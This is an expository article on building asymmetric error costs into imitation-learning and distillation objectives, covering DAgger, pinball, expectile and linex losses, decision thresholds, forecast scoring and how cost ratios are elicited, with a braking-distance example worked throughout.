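# Encoding asymmetric costs of error into imitation and distillation objectives

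## What a symmetric loss leaves out

A machine-learning model learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Most of the common losses are symmetric, meaning they depend on the size of an error but not its direction. For example, a model might predict the distance a car needs to stop. If the car needs 40 metres, a prediction of 45 makes it brake slightly early, while a prediction of 35 makes it brake too late, and it may hit the obstacle. Squared error, the usual loss for numerical predictions, is 25 in both cases.

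Encoding asymmetric costs means building the difference between those two mistakes into how a model learns or how people use its predictions. It starts with a cost ratio, which is how many times worse an error in the dangerous direction is than an equal error in the other direction. The less harmful direction, here too long a distance, is the cautious side. A margin is the amount by which a designer deliberately moves a prediction or an action toward the cautious side.

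The problem also arises outside driving. In *Predictive Machine Learning of Objective Boundaries for Solving COPs*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2021) trained models to assist software that searches for the best schedule or plan. Each model estimates a bound on the best achievable result, and the software ignores everything beyond it. A bound that is too loose wastes some search time, but one that is too tight excludes the best solution and can leave the software with no solution at all. Spieker and Gotlieb point out that mean squared error treats both errors alike, so they used an asymmetric loss and adjusted the training labels to guard against overly tight bounds. Their estimated bounds reduced the range to search by 60 to 88% on seven test problems.

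### Learning from an expert or a teacher

Imitation learning trains a model on records of what an expert did. It suits tasks such as driving and conversation, where demonstrations exist but a good numerical statement of the goal is hard to write (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The simplest form is behavior cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation (or "state") as the input and the expert's action as the target. The result is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022) lists ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest well-known work.

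A cloned policy learns only from situations that the expert reached, but its own mistakes take it elsewhere. In driving, a small steering error puts the car where the expert never was, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes how quickly predictions can deteriorate from there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to ten mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

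Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which they tested on a racing game and other tasks. A policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and a new policy learns from all the data collected so far. This cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can choose some of the actions itself, because a poor policy reaches situations that a better one would never meet. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

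The method has a new use in training language models that act over many turns. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train small models to repair software. Its 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing training method the paper tested.

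Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can also achieve linear growth in error, given a logarithmic loss, an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step. They also assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. That is a strong assumption here, because such a learner's errors disappear as it gets more data. With continuous actions such as steering angles, errors can compound exponentially, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

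In distillation, the expert is another model, called the teacher. A student model, often a smaller one, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The teacher gives a probability for every option, so the student learns from the relative probabilities as well as the top choice. A student that writes text continues from its own earlier words, so it drifts as a cloned driver does. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the current practice of teaching students on their own outputs back to DAgger.

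### The standard losses

For an action that is a number, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is squared error, with ŷ for the prediction and y for the target:

(ŷ − y)²

For a choice among separate options, the model gives each option a a probability p(a). If the expert chose a, the loss is −ln p(a), which is small when the model gave that choice a high probability. Cross-entropy extends this to a target that is itself a set of probabilities q, such as a teacher's output:

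H(q, p) = −Σ q(a) ln p(a)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the target's:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) ln (q(a) / p(a)) = H(q, p) − H(q)

The last term, H(q), is the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability. Training the student does not change H(q), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

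Neither formula depends on what the actions do. Suppose a teacher splits its probability evenly between braking and holding speed. A student that puts 0.9 on braking and one that puts 0.9 on holding speed both have a KL divergence of 0.51 from the teacher. The asymmetry of KL that textbooks often mention is between the roles of teacher and student, not between actions. Exchanging q and p in the formula gives 0.37 instead of 0.51 for both students.

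When language models are trained by imitation, the same even weighting applies to tokens, the word fragments they produce one at a time. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on training agents that operate websites, notes that the cloning loss weights every token in a response equally, whether it belongs to the executed action or to filler in the reasoning. A token that determines whether the agent submits a payment therefore counts as much as a filler token.

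Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. Modifying the loss can easily destroy this useful property. If a pedestrian steps out on 20% of occasions of a certain kind, the expected cross-entropy for a predicted probability q is −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.2. Squared error on probabilities is also proper, but absolute error is not. The expected absolute error is 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q, so a model that minimizes it gives the pedestrian zero probability of stepping out.

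A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives an event a 20% chance, the event happens about a fifth of the time. A calibrated model can still be of little use, for instance if it gives the overall average every time.

A warning system uses such a probability to decide whether to sound an alarm. It can sound one when there is no danger (a false positive) or stay silent when there is (a false negative). Cross-entropy penalizes both errors equally. If the model assigned a probability of only 0.1 to the actual outcome, the loss is about 2.3, whether that outcome was a pedestrian or an empty road.

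### Why the remaining error matters

If a model matched its target exactly in every situation, the choice among sensible losses would make no difference. Squared error is zero when prediction and target coincide, and so is a loss that multiplies every underestimate by ten. The choice matters only when some error is unavoidable, because it determines where that error goes.

Suppose that wet roads the model can't tell apart require stopping distances of 35, 40 or 45 metres equally often. Predicting 40 minimises the average squared error but leaves the car five metres short on a third of its stops. If the loss is instead 10 for each metre too few and 1 for each metre too many, predicting 45 gives an average loss of 5, against about 18 for predicting 40. In general, the best margin depends on the ratio between the two penalties and on how widely the outcomes spread.

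Song and Zheng describe a teacher whose distribution q has two peaks and a student whose distribution p can have only one. Minimizing KL(q ‖ p) makes the student cover both peaks and put more weight between them, while minimizing KL(p ‖ q) makes it settle near one. This matters in driving if the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, because the average of the two actions steers straight at it. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this averaging of strategies from errors in fitting the available actions and from drift into unfamiliar situations.

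Error remains for several reasons, most of which appear in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025):

- Noise. The same action in the same situation can turn out differently, and human experts hesitate, overshoot turns and contradict themselves.
- Missing inputs. A model that cannot observe tyre wear has to treat its effect as noise. A better sensor would remove this error, while true randomness stays.
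- Limited capacity. The model may be too small or too simple to represent what the expert does.
- Scarce data. The demonstrations cover only some variations of the task.
- New situations. The model ends up where nobody demonstrated anything, often through its own mistakes.

Distillation from a teacher's full probabilities removes part of the noise, because a fixed teacher always gives the same probabilities for the same input. But a student can still fail to match its teacher closely, even when it is large enough to do so. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that an exact copy was possible in principle. With a small network and handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images once there was enough data. With a larger network and photographs in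 100 categories, agreement was far lower, even after the researchers added artificially generated images. They identify the difficulty of optimization as a key reason.

The imperfect students in that experiment were sometimes more accurate than their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found only weak correlations between a language model's fidelity to its teacher and its performance. Departures from the teacher are therefore normal and can even improve average accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't measure how many departures are in the dangerous direction, so a student can be more accurate than its teacher and still be riskier.

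### Three asymmetries that are easy to confuse

In the braking example, the asymmetry is in the direction of the error. For the same car on the same road, five metres too few is worse than five metres too many.

The same error can also do more harm in one situation than in another. Leaving five metres too few to brake does no harm in an empty car park but may kill someone when the car is behind a stationary lorry. Ross and colleagues capture part of this difference in a quantity u. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s and leaving every later step to the expert. Then u is an upper limit on how much Q(s, a) can exceed the cost of taking the expert's action in s. It stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but it can grow with the run length T if one wrong action spoils the rest of the run. A DAgger policy's expected cost exceeds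 the expert's by at most roughly uTε, so when u grows in proportion to T, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Foster and colleagues use almost the same quantity and call it the recoverability parameter.

A single limit for a whole task hides how the underlying cost difference varies with the situation and the action. That variation shows how much error a situation tolerates and which direction of error is dangerous, but standard training uses neither. In the comparison of training methods by Li and colleagues, cloning and DAgger both give every expert label a weight of exactly one. DAgger changes the situations a model learns from, but not the weight on each error. Song and Zheng's general distillation objective does include a weight for each state, but within a state it measures disagreement by a divergence, which does not account for what the actions do.

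Rarity is a third matter, and people often mistake it for cost. Emergency stops might make up 1% of the driving data. A model that never predicts one is right 99% of the time, so a common response is to weight the rare examples more heavily, say 99 to 1. Under cross-entropy the weight multiplies the odds, so odds of 1 to 99 become even, and the model predicts a 50% chance where the true chance is 1%. A system that brakes at 50% now behaves as if a missed stop cost 99 times as much as a needless one. That ratio may be right, but it came from counting examples rather than from assessing the costs. An event can be rare and harmless, like an unusual paint colour on the car ahead, or frequent and dangerous. Rarity does cause trouble by limiting the supply of data, since having few examples of an event leaves more error in the model's predictions about it.

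A designer who knows that errors in one direction are worse must still decide how cautious the system should be, and whether to add that caution during training or when acting on the model's outputs. A car that allows twice the necessary distance at every junction is unlikely to hit anything, but it holds up everyone behind it. If the training loss weights the worse errors more heavily, the model's outputs may no longer be unbiased forecasts. Applying the weights at the decision stage leaves the forecasts unchanged, but the decision is then only as good as the model's probabilities.

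## The best prediction when one error costs more than the other

Errors often have unequal costs outside safety too. *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger, 1999) gives everyday examples: reaching an airport ten minutes early or late, and booking a lecture room with 20 seats too many or too few. A sensible person leans toward the less costly mistake, and economists have worked out exactly how far to lean for several kinds of loss.

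### Pinball loss and quantiles

The simplest asymmetric loss charges a fixed price per unit of error, with a different price on each side. Let Y be the outcome, such as the distance a car will need to stop, and ŷ the prediction. If each unit of underprediction costs a and each unit of overprediction costs b, the loss is

a(Y − ŷ) when Y is above ŷ

b(ŷ − Y) when Y is at or below ŷ

This loss is called pinball loss, or linlin in econometrics, because it is linear on both sides of zero error. When underprediction is the dangerous error, the cost ratio is a/b.

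To find the best prediction, consider raising ŷ slightly. If the outcome turns out to be above ŷ, each extra unit saves a. If it turns out to be below, each extra unit costs b. Write F(ŷ) for the probability that the outcome is at or below ŷ. The expected loss then changes at the rate

bF(ŷ) − a(1 − F(ŷ))

As long as this rate is negative, raising the prediction pays. The best prediction is the point where the rate reaches zero, which is the first-order condition:

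F(ŷ) = a / (a + b)

The τ quantile is the value that an outcome stays at or below with probability τ, and it can be read off the outcome's cumulative distribution. The best prediction under pinball loss is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile. This is the median when the costs are equal and the 90% quantile when a is nine times b. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) give this derivation in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* and point out that it does not require a normal distribution.

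At a cost ratio of nine to one, the best prediction leaves the car short on one stop in ten, whatever the shape of the distribution. The result works in reverse too, so a designer who would accept a shortfall only once in 10,000 stops is in effect using a cost ratio of 9,999 to 1.

Suppose the distance a car needs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and each metre too few costs nine times as much as each metre too many. For a normal outcome with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best prediction is

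ŷ = μ + zσ, where z = Φ⁻¹(a / (a + b))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. For 90% it gives 1.28, so the margin is 6.4 metres and the best prediction is 46.4 metres. The expected cost is (a + b)σφ(z), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, which comes to 10 × 5 × 0.1755, or 8.8. Predicting the mean sets z to zero and raises the expected cost to 10 × 5 × 0.3989, or 19.9. The margin therefore cuts the expected cost by more than half, although it makes predictions less accurate on average when errors in both directions count equally.

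This assumes the designer knows the distribution, but usually they have only records of past stops, each with its own speed, road surface and load. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed how to fit a linear model directly to such records by minimizing the total pinball loss. The fitted model estimates the chosen quantile for each combination of inputs. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces asymmetric linear loss back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888, and the fitting of lines by absolute errors to the 18th century. As far as Koenker knows, nobody before the mid-1970s had considered regression for quantiles other than the median.

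If the model includes a constant term, the share of training records below the fitted surface is close to τ, which makes the fit easy to check. Koenker shows that with n records, p coefficients and N records strictly below the surface, τ lies between N/n and (N + p)/n, barring coincidences in the data. For 1,000 recorded stops, five coefficients and a target of 90%, between 895 and 900 stops must fall below the predictions. A count outside that range means something went wrong in the fitting. The count covers only the training data as a whole, so the predictions may still be too low on wet roads and too high on dry ones.

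The same loss can train a nonlinear model, such as a neural network. The model learns the prediction and its margin together, so it needs only one output. The designer does not have to assume that errors are normally distributed.

### Squared and exponential penalties

Under pinball loss, the tenth metre of a shortfall costs no more than the first. If large errors are disproportionately bad, a designer can square the errors before weighting them:

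a(Y − ŷ)² when Y is above ŷ

b(ŷ − Y)² when Y is at or below ŷ

Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, developed regression with this loss as an alternative to quantile regression that is much simpler to calculate. Its best prediction is an expectile. The first-order condition is

a × (average shortfall) = b × (average excess)

The average shortfall and the average excess are both taken over all cases, counting zero where there is none. A quantile balances how often the two errors occur, while an expectile also accounts for their sizes. With equal weights, the expectile is the mean.

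No simple formula gives the expectile of a normal distribution, but a computer finds it quickly. In the braking example, the nine-to-one expectile is about 44.3 metres. The average shortfall there is 0.54 metres and the average excess is 4.85, nine times as much. The margin of 4.3 metres is smaller than the 6.4 metres for pinball loss because squaring penalises a large excess heavily and a shortfall of a few centimetres very little.

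*Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Cain and Janssen, 1995) tabulates both margins for normal errors. The squared version gives the smaller margin at every unequal ratio listed. The table below combines some of the paper's values with others calculated from the same equations. Margins are in standard deviations, and the last column compares the expected pinball loss of the best prediction with that of predicting the mean.

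| Cost ratio | Quantile to predict | Pinball margin | Expectile margin | Pinball cost relative to predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.43 | 0.28 | 91% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 1.28 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 99 | 99% | 2.33 | 1.72 | 7% |

At a cost ratio of 1.5, the best margin saves only 3%, so a designer may reasonably leave it out, but at a ratio of 99 it removes nearly all of the cost. The best margin grows slowly as the ratio rises. Raising the ratio from 9 to 99 adds only about one standard deviation to the margin, and doubling it from 9 to 18 would lengthen the predicted braking distance by 1.7 metres.

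An expectile's failure rate depends on the shape of the distribution. At a cost ratio of nine to one, the predicted stopping distance is too short 19% of the time if distances are normal, but 25% of the time if they spread evenly over a range. Unlike a quantile, the expectile also depends on how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the longest 5% of stops each need another 20 metres because of ice. The 90% quantile stays at 46.4 metres, because those stops were already above it, although the expected pinball cost doubles from 8.8 to 17.8. The expectile moves from 44.3 to 49.4 metres. Koenker counts the quantile's insensitivity as an advantage because it protects an estimate from outliers, but in a safety problem the outliers may be the cases that matter.

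Linex loss goes further. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s for property tax assessment. It grows roughly exponentially on the dangerous side and roughly linearly on the other. With underprediction as the dangerous error, it is

c[exp(λ(Y − ŷ)) − λ(Y − ŷ) − 1]

The positive number λ controls how steeply the penalty rises, and c only sets the units. Differentiating with respect to ŷ and setting the expected value to zero gives E[exp(λ(Y − ŷ))] = 1, and therefore

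ŷ = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λY)]

For a normal outcome, E[exp(λY)] equals exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), so the best prediction is

ŷ = μ + λσ²/2

*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) has the same result with a minus sign, because overprediction is the worse error there. As λ approaches zero, linex loss becomes nearly the same as squared error and the margin disappears.

The linex margin grows with the variance σ², so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it, while the pinball and expectile margins only double. Under linex loss, the cost ratio also depends on the size of the error. Suppose a designer sets λ to 0.638 per metre, so that a 5-metre shortfall costs nine times as much as a 5-metre excess. The ratio is then only 1.5 for 1-metre errors, but 108 for 10-metre errors. With a standard deviation of 5 metres, the best prediction is 48.0 metres, and the car stops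 short about 5.5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the margin shrinks to 0.3 metres, and the car stops short more than a third of the time, though almost always by very little.

### Why a fixed margin can be worse than none

People often add the same safety margin to every prediction. The theory behind this starts with Granger's *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted in 2001), which proposes adding a constant to the ordinary forecast as a "useful, although suboptimal" way to allow for unequal costs. For a Gaussian process, whose values jointly follow a normal distribution, however, Granger showed that the mean plus a constant is the best forecast.

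In a Gaussian process, forecasts a given number of steps ahead are equally uncertain at every date, so the best forecast under a given loss is the mean plus a constant margin. Many economic and financial series have calm and turbulent periods, so Christoffersen and Diebold assumed only that each outcome is normal given what the forecaster knows at the time, with a variance that can change. They proved that the best forecast is still the mean plus a margin, but the margin depends on the current variance as well as the loss. It is zσ for pinball loss and λσ²/2 for linex loss, where σ is the current conditional standard deviation. If outcomes are not normal, the best margin can also depend on other features of the distribution, such as its skew.

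On dry, level roads, the car's stopping distance might vary with a standard deviation of only 1 metre, so the right margin is 1.3 metres. An engineer who keeps the 6.4-metre margin that suited the more uncertain conditions leaves more than five unnecessary metres at nearly every stop. The table shows the expected pinball loss for three levels of uncertainty when one error is weighted nine times as heavily as the other.

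| Standard deviation | No margin | Fixed margin of 6.4 m | Right margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.8 (margin 1.3 m) |
| 5 m | 19.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 (margin 6.4 m) |
| 10 m | 39.9 | 22.2 | 17.6 (margin 12.8 m) |

In the first row the fixed margin is worse than no margin, as it is whenever the standard deviation is below about 1.6 metres. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same pattern for pinball and linex loss. When uncertainty is low enough, the plain mean beats a forecast whose margin suits average conditions.

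The last row, where the standard deviation is 10 metres, matters more for safety. The fixed margin still beats no margin, but the car stops short 26% of the time instead of the intended 10%. A fixed margin is thus too large when the standard deviation is small and too small when it is large.

A fixed margin tuned on a given mix of cases still cannot do worse on that mix than no margin, because zero was one of the options. But its average can hide poor results in the calm cases, and the guarantee no longer holds when the mix changes, so a margin tuned in winter may do worse than no margin in summer.

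Granger (1999) shows that the best margin is kσ, with the same k in every case, if cases differ only in their mean and spread and if multiplying every error by a constant multiplies every cost by a constant. A designer then needs only one number from the loss and an estimate of σ for each case. Pinball loss and weighted squared error meet the second condition. Linex loss does not, so its margin scales with the variance instead.

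A model trained with squared error outputs a mean but not the estimate of spread that this rule needs. Granger generally advises supplying the whole predicted distribution, so that users with different loss functions can each compute their own best prediction. The alternative is to train on the asymmetric loss itself. Christoffersen and Diebold do something similar for losses that have no closed-form solution. They write the prediction as a polynomial in the mean and variance, and choose the coefficients that minimize average loss over a long simulated series. In both cases the model's inputs must carry information about how uncertain the situation is. For example, a network can learn to leave more room in rain only if its inputs show that it is raining.

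One can also test whether a constant margin is good enough. Newey and Powell used their estimators to build tests of whether the errors have the same spread in all cases and whether they are symmetric. If the spread varies strongly with speed or weather, a single margin will be too large in some cases and too small in others, as the table shows.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many safety decisions have only two options, such as whether to brake for something that may be a pedestrian. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, c_FP the cost of a false positive (braking for nothing) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to brake for a pedestrian). If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and not braking has an expected cost of pc_FN. Braking is the better choice when

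p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states this rule in general form. With equal costs the threshold is 50%, which standard classifiers use implicitly. If a false negative costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1%, so the car should brake even when there is very probably nobody there. At that cost ratio, it is correct for 99 in 100 of the alarms raised right at the threshold to be false.

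When correct decisions also have costs, the rule should use the difference in cost between the wrong action and the right one, calculated separately for each true state. Braking for a real pedestrian, for example, still delays the passengers and may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose that braking always costs 1, failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 100, and driving on along an empty road costs nothing. The differences are then 1 for an empty road and 99 for a pedestrian, so the threshold is 1%. Using the raw costs by mistake would give 1/101, which is close, but the gap widens when the costs of acting are large. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that adding a constant to both costs for the same true state never changes which action is best, which is why only the differences matter.

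The threshold can differ from case to case, just as a margin can. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyed customers. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

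(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is 23% for a $50 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment. A bank that used one threshold for both would refuse too many small payments or approve too many large ones.

This rule and the quantile rule are the same result. A braking system might lengthen its prediction one metre at a time. Adding a metre the car turns out not to need is a false positive, with cost b, and leaving out a metre it does need is a false negative, with cost a. The system should keep adding metres while the probability of needing more exceeds b/(a + b), so it stops where the probability of needing no more is a/(a + b), which is the quantile from the first-order condition. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proves that every loss whose best prediction is a given quantile is a weighted mixture of very simple losses, each corresponding to one decision threshold, and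 that a similar result holds for expectiles. If one model does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under every loss in that family, so we can prefer it without choosing a particular loss.

### Scoring a prediction that leans on purpose

A prediction with a deliberate margin is biased and will score worse on a standard accuracy test. Zellner made this point about economic forecasts, where researchers had often treated consistent bias as evidence of irrationality. A review by the economist Victor Zarnowitz had found that almost all forecasters underestimated inflation and mostly overestimated real growth. Zellner answered that forecasters should be biased when their errors have unequal costs. The pattern Zarnowitz found might reflect irrationality, peculiarities of the period or a rational response to costs, and no one could tell which from the errors alone.

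A score that doesn't match the purpose of a forecast can make the better forecast look far worse. *Mincer-Zarnowitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Guler, Ng and Xiao, 2014) reports simulations of series in which each value depends on the one before, with 400 forecasts per series, each made from the preceding 100 values. In one series, forecasts of the 90% quantile had a root mean squared error of 5.18, against 3.22 for forecasts of the median. When the score matched the forecasts' purpose by weighting underprediction nine to one, the quantile forecasts did better, with an average loss of 1.14 against 2.49 for the median forecasts.

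Common scores can also contain an asymmetry that nobody chose. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the true model and predicted its mean, an "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on mean absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and won by a wide margin on absolute percentage error. The optimist won on relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

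The statistician lost because the mean is not the best prediction under any of those three scores. Absolute percentage error favors low predictions, since the same error counts for more when the outcome is small. In the braking example, it would move the best prediction about 0.6 metres below 40, toward the dangerous side. Gneiting recommends either stating the loss before anyone makes a prediction, or naming the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and scoring it with a loss that fits.

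Some quantities have no such loss. One is conditional value-at-risk, a measure popular in finance. It is the average outcome within the worst share of cases, such as the average stopping distance over the longest 10% of stops. Gneiting shows that no loss has it as the best prediction in general, so a designer who wants a cautious model to predict it cannot simply make it the target of a single training loss, as one can with a quantile or an expectile.

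### Choosing among the losses

The choice of loss depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. Pinball loss fits harm that grows in proportion to the error, and braking distance can be such a case. If a car slows at a constant rate and starts braking x metres too late, it reaches the obstacle with kinetic energy proportional to x. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, braking one metre too late means an impact at about 14 km/h, and braking five metres too late means an impact at about 32 km/h, with five times the energy. If harm is proportional to energy, pinball loss is right for predictions that are too short. For predictions that are too long, it assumes that lost time grows in proportion to the extra metres, which needs separate justification.

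The best prediction can be a quantile even when the loss is not exactly proportional to the size of the error. Gneiting gives the full set of losses for which this holds, including any loss that converts the prediction and the outcome to another increasing scale, such as a logarithmic one, and then applies pinball loss. The best prediction is the same quantile on every such scale. Pinball loss is also the natural choice when the requirement is a failure rate, such as stopping short no more than once in 100 stops, because the rate determines the cost ratio.

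Weighted squared error suits harm that grows faster than the size of the error. It treats a shortfall of two metres as four times as bad as a shortfall of one, and a shortfall of ten metres as a hundred times as bad. If the chance of a fatal injury rises faster than impact energy, this is the better description of the harm from underprediction. But it also squares overpredictions, and twenty unnecessary metres of braking distance are probably not a hundred times as bad as two. Granger (1999) notes that joining one cost function for positive errors to another for negative errors gives a valid cost function, so a designer can square the shortfalls and leave the excesses linear. Another option is to use a power between one and two for both sides. *The kth power expectile regression* studies this family, which includes pinball loss (power one) and weighted squared error (power two) as special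 cases.

Linex loss suits harm that multiplies with each further metre of error. Few physical harms do this indefinitely. A crash at 100 km/h is much worse than one at 50, but past some speed everyone in the car dies and going faster adds little harm. The exponential also gives rare, extreme errors so much influence that one mislabeled record can distort the result. With λ at 0.638, a training example with a 10-metre shortfall produces a gradient nearly 590 times as large as one with a large error on the cautious side. Under pinball loss, the gradient's size never exceeds a on one side and b on the other. If outcomes have heavy tails, the expected linex loss may be infinite for every prediction, leaving no best prediction to learn. Linex loss is convenient when errors are close to normal and a designer wants a formula for the best prediction, but the designer should check that the outcomes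 don't have heavy tails, where data are scarcest.

When it is unclear how harm grows with the size of an error, computing the margin under more than one loss is worthwhile. Cain and Janssen did this for a real-estate agent pricing houses, whose overestimates cost nearly one and a half times as much as underestimates. They fitted three losses to the same answers about likely costs. For a house with a predicted price of $111,195 and a standard deviation of about $8,350, the recommended reduction was $2,030 under pinball loss, $1,211 under weighted squared error and $740 under linex loss. The agent found all three plausible, though the two smaller ones seemed somewhat low. The choice mattered little in that case, because ignoring the asymmetry altogether raised the expected loss by only 1 to 3%. At the cost ratios that arise in safety problems, a nearly threefold difference in the margin would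 matter much more.

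## Finding out how much worse one error is

The formulas so far assume a known cost ratio. In practice, a designer can set the ratio by judging the harms, infer it from how people already forecast or act, or avoid needing it by limiting how often the dangerous error may happen.

### Asking how many false alarms one miss is worth

The most direct approach is to ask people how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. By Elkan's threshold rule, a patient should then have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 20%.

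*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports an experiment on screening for colorectal cancer with CT scans. Participants chose how many more healthy people the test could wrongly flag in exchange for finding an extra 10% of cancers. The median professional accepted false alarms for a further 25% of healthy people, and the median patient for a further 85%. Only 0.2% of the people screened have cancer, so an extra 10% is 20 more cancers found per 100,000 people. The median professional therefore accepted about 25,000 more false alarms to find those 20 cancers, or about 1,250 per cancer, and the median patient accepted about 4,250 per cancer.

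For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the ratios were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals. But patients' answers in percentages were closer, at 55% for polyps and 85% for cancer. Most of the gap between 22 and 4,250 arises because the calculation uses a rate of polyps about a hundred times the rate of cancer. If participants were reacting to the percentages rather than the counts, the ratios are a poor measure of how much they value finding a cancer. Asking about numbers of people is safer.

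Opinions within one group can also differ too widely for a single ratio to represent them well. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a US survey of 479 people in 2000. To save one life, 80% would accept 100 false positives, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

A designer can instead check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Decision curve analysis does this by computing a model's net benefit at each probability threshold t:

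net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t/(1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies this formula to 569 tissue samples, with thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a miss is treated as 19 times as costly as a false alarm, and at 30%, 2.3 times. Over most of that range, using the model to decide which samples needed expert review was better than sending all or none of them. People who disagree about the ratio could therefore still agree to use the model, although they would set different thresholds.

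### Ratios in published engineering systems

Engineering competitions sometimes publish an exact price for each direction of error. In 2008, NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* asked entrants to predict how many more cycles a machine could run before it failed. The data came from a simulated turbofan engine. Predicting too long a life is the dangerous error, because the failure then comes sooner than expected. With d for the predicted life minus the actual life, the organizers' FAQ, PHM Challenge (2008), gives the penalty as

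exp(d/10) − 1 when the predicted life is too long

exp(−d/13) − 1 when the predicted life is too short

The cost ratio is 1.3 for very small errors, 1.7 for errors of 20 cycles and 3.2 for errors of 50. These ratios are low for a jet engine, but "failure" here meant reaching a limit for safe operation, which the FAQ compares to wearing out a set of tires. The size of an error matters much more than its direction. One overestimate of 50 cycles carries a penalty of 147 points, as much as 86 overestimates of 10 cycles.

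Entrants adapted to this score. Ramasso and Saxena report in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* that the winning team capped its predictions to reduce the risk of large penalties for late ones. The organizers had changed the mix of remaining lives in the final test data, partly as a check on such caps. On those data, the best-scoring entry had a slightly larger average error than the runner-up, 16.2 cycles against 15.4.

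A newer engine competition, the PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025), squares each error and doubles the result if the prediction was late. It then divides by 1 + 0.01y, where y is the true number of cycles left, so an error made 1,000 cycles before the event counts one-eleventh as much as the same error made just before it. Neither competition's rules explain how the organizers chose the numbers.

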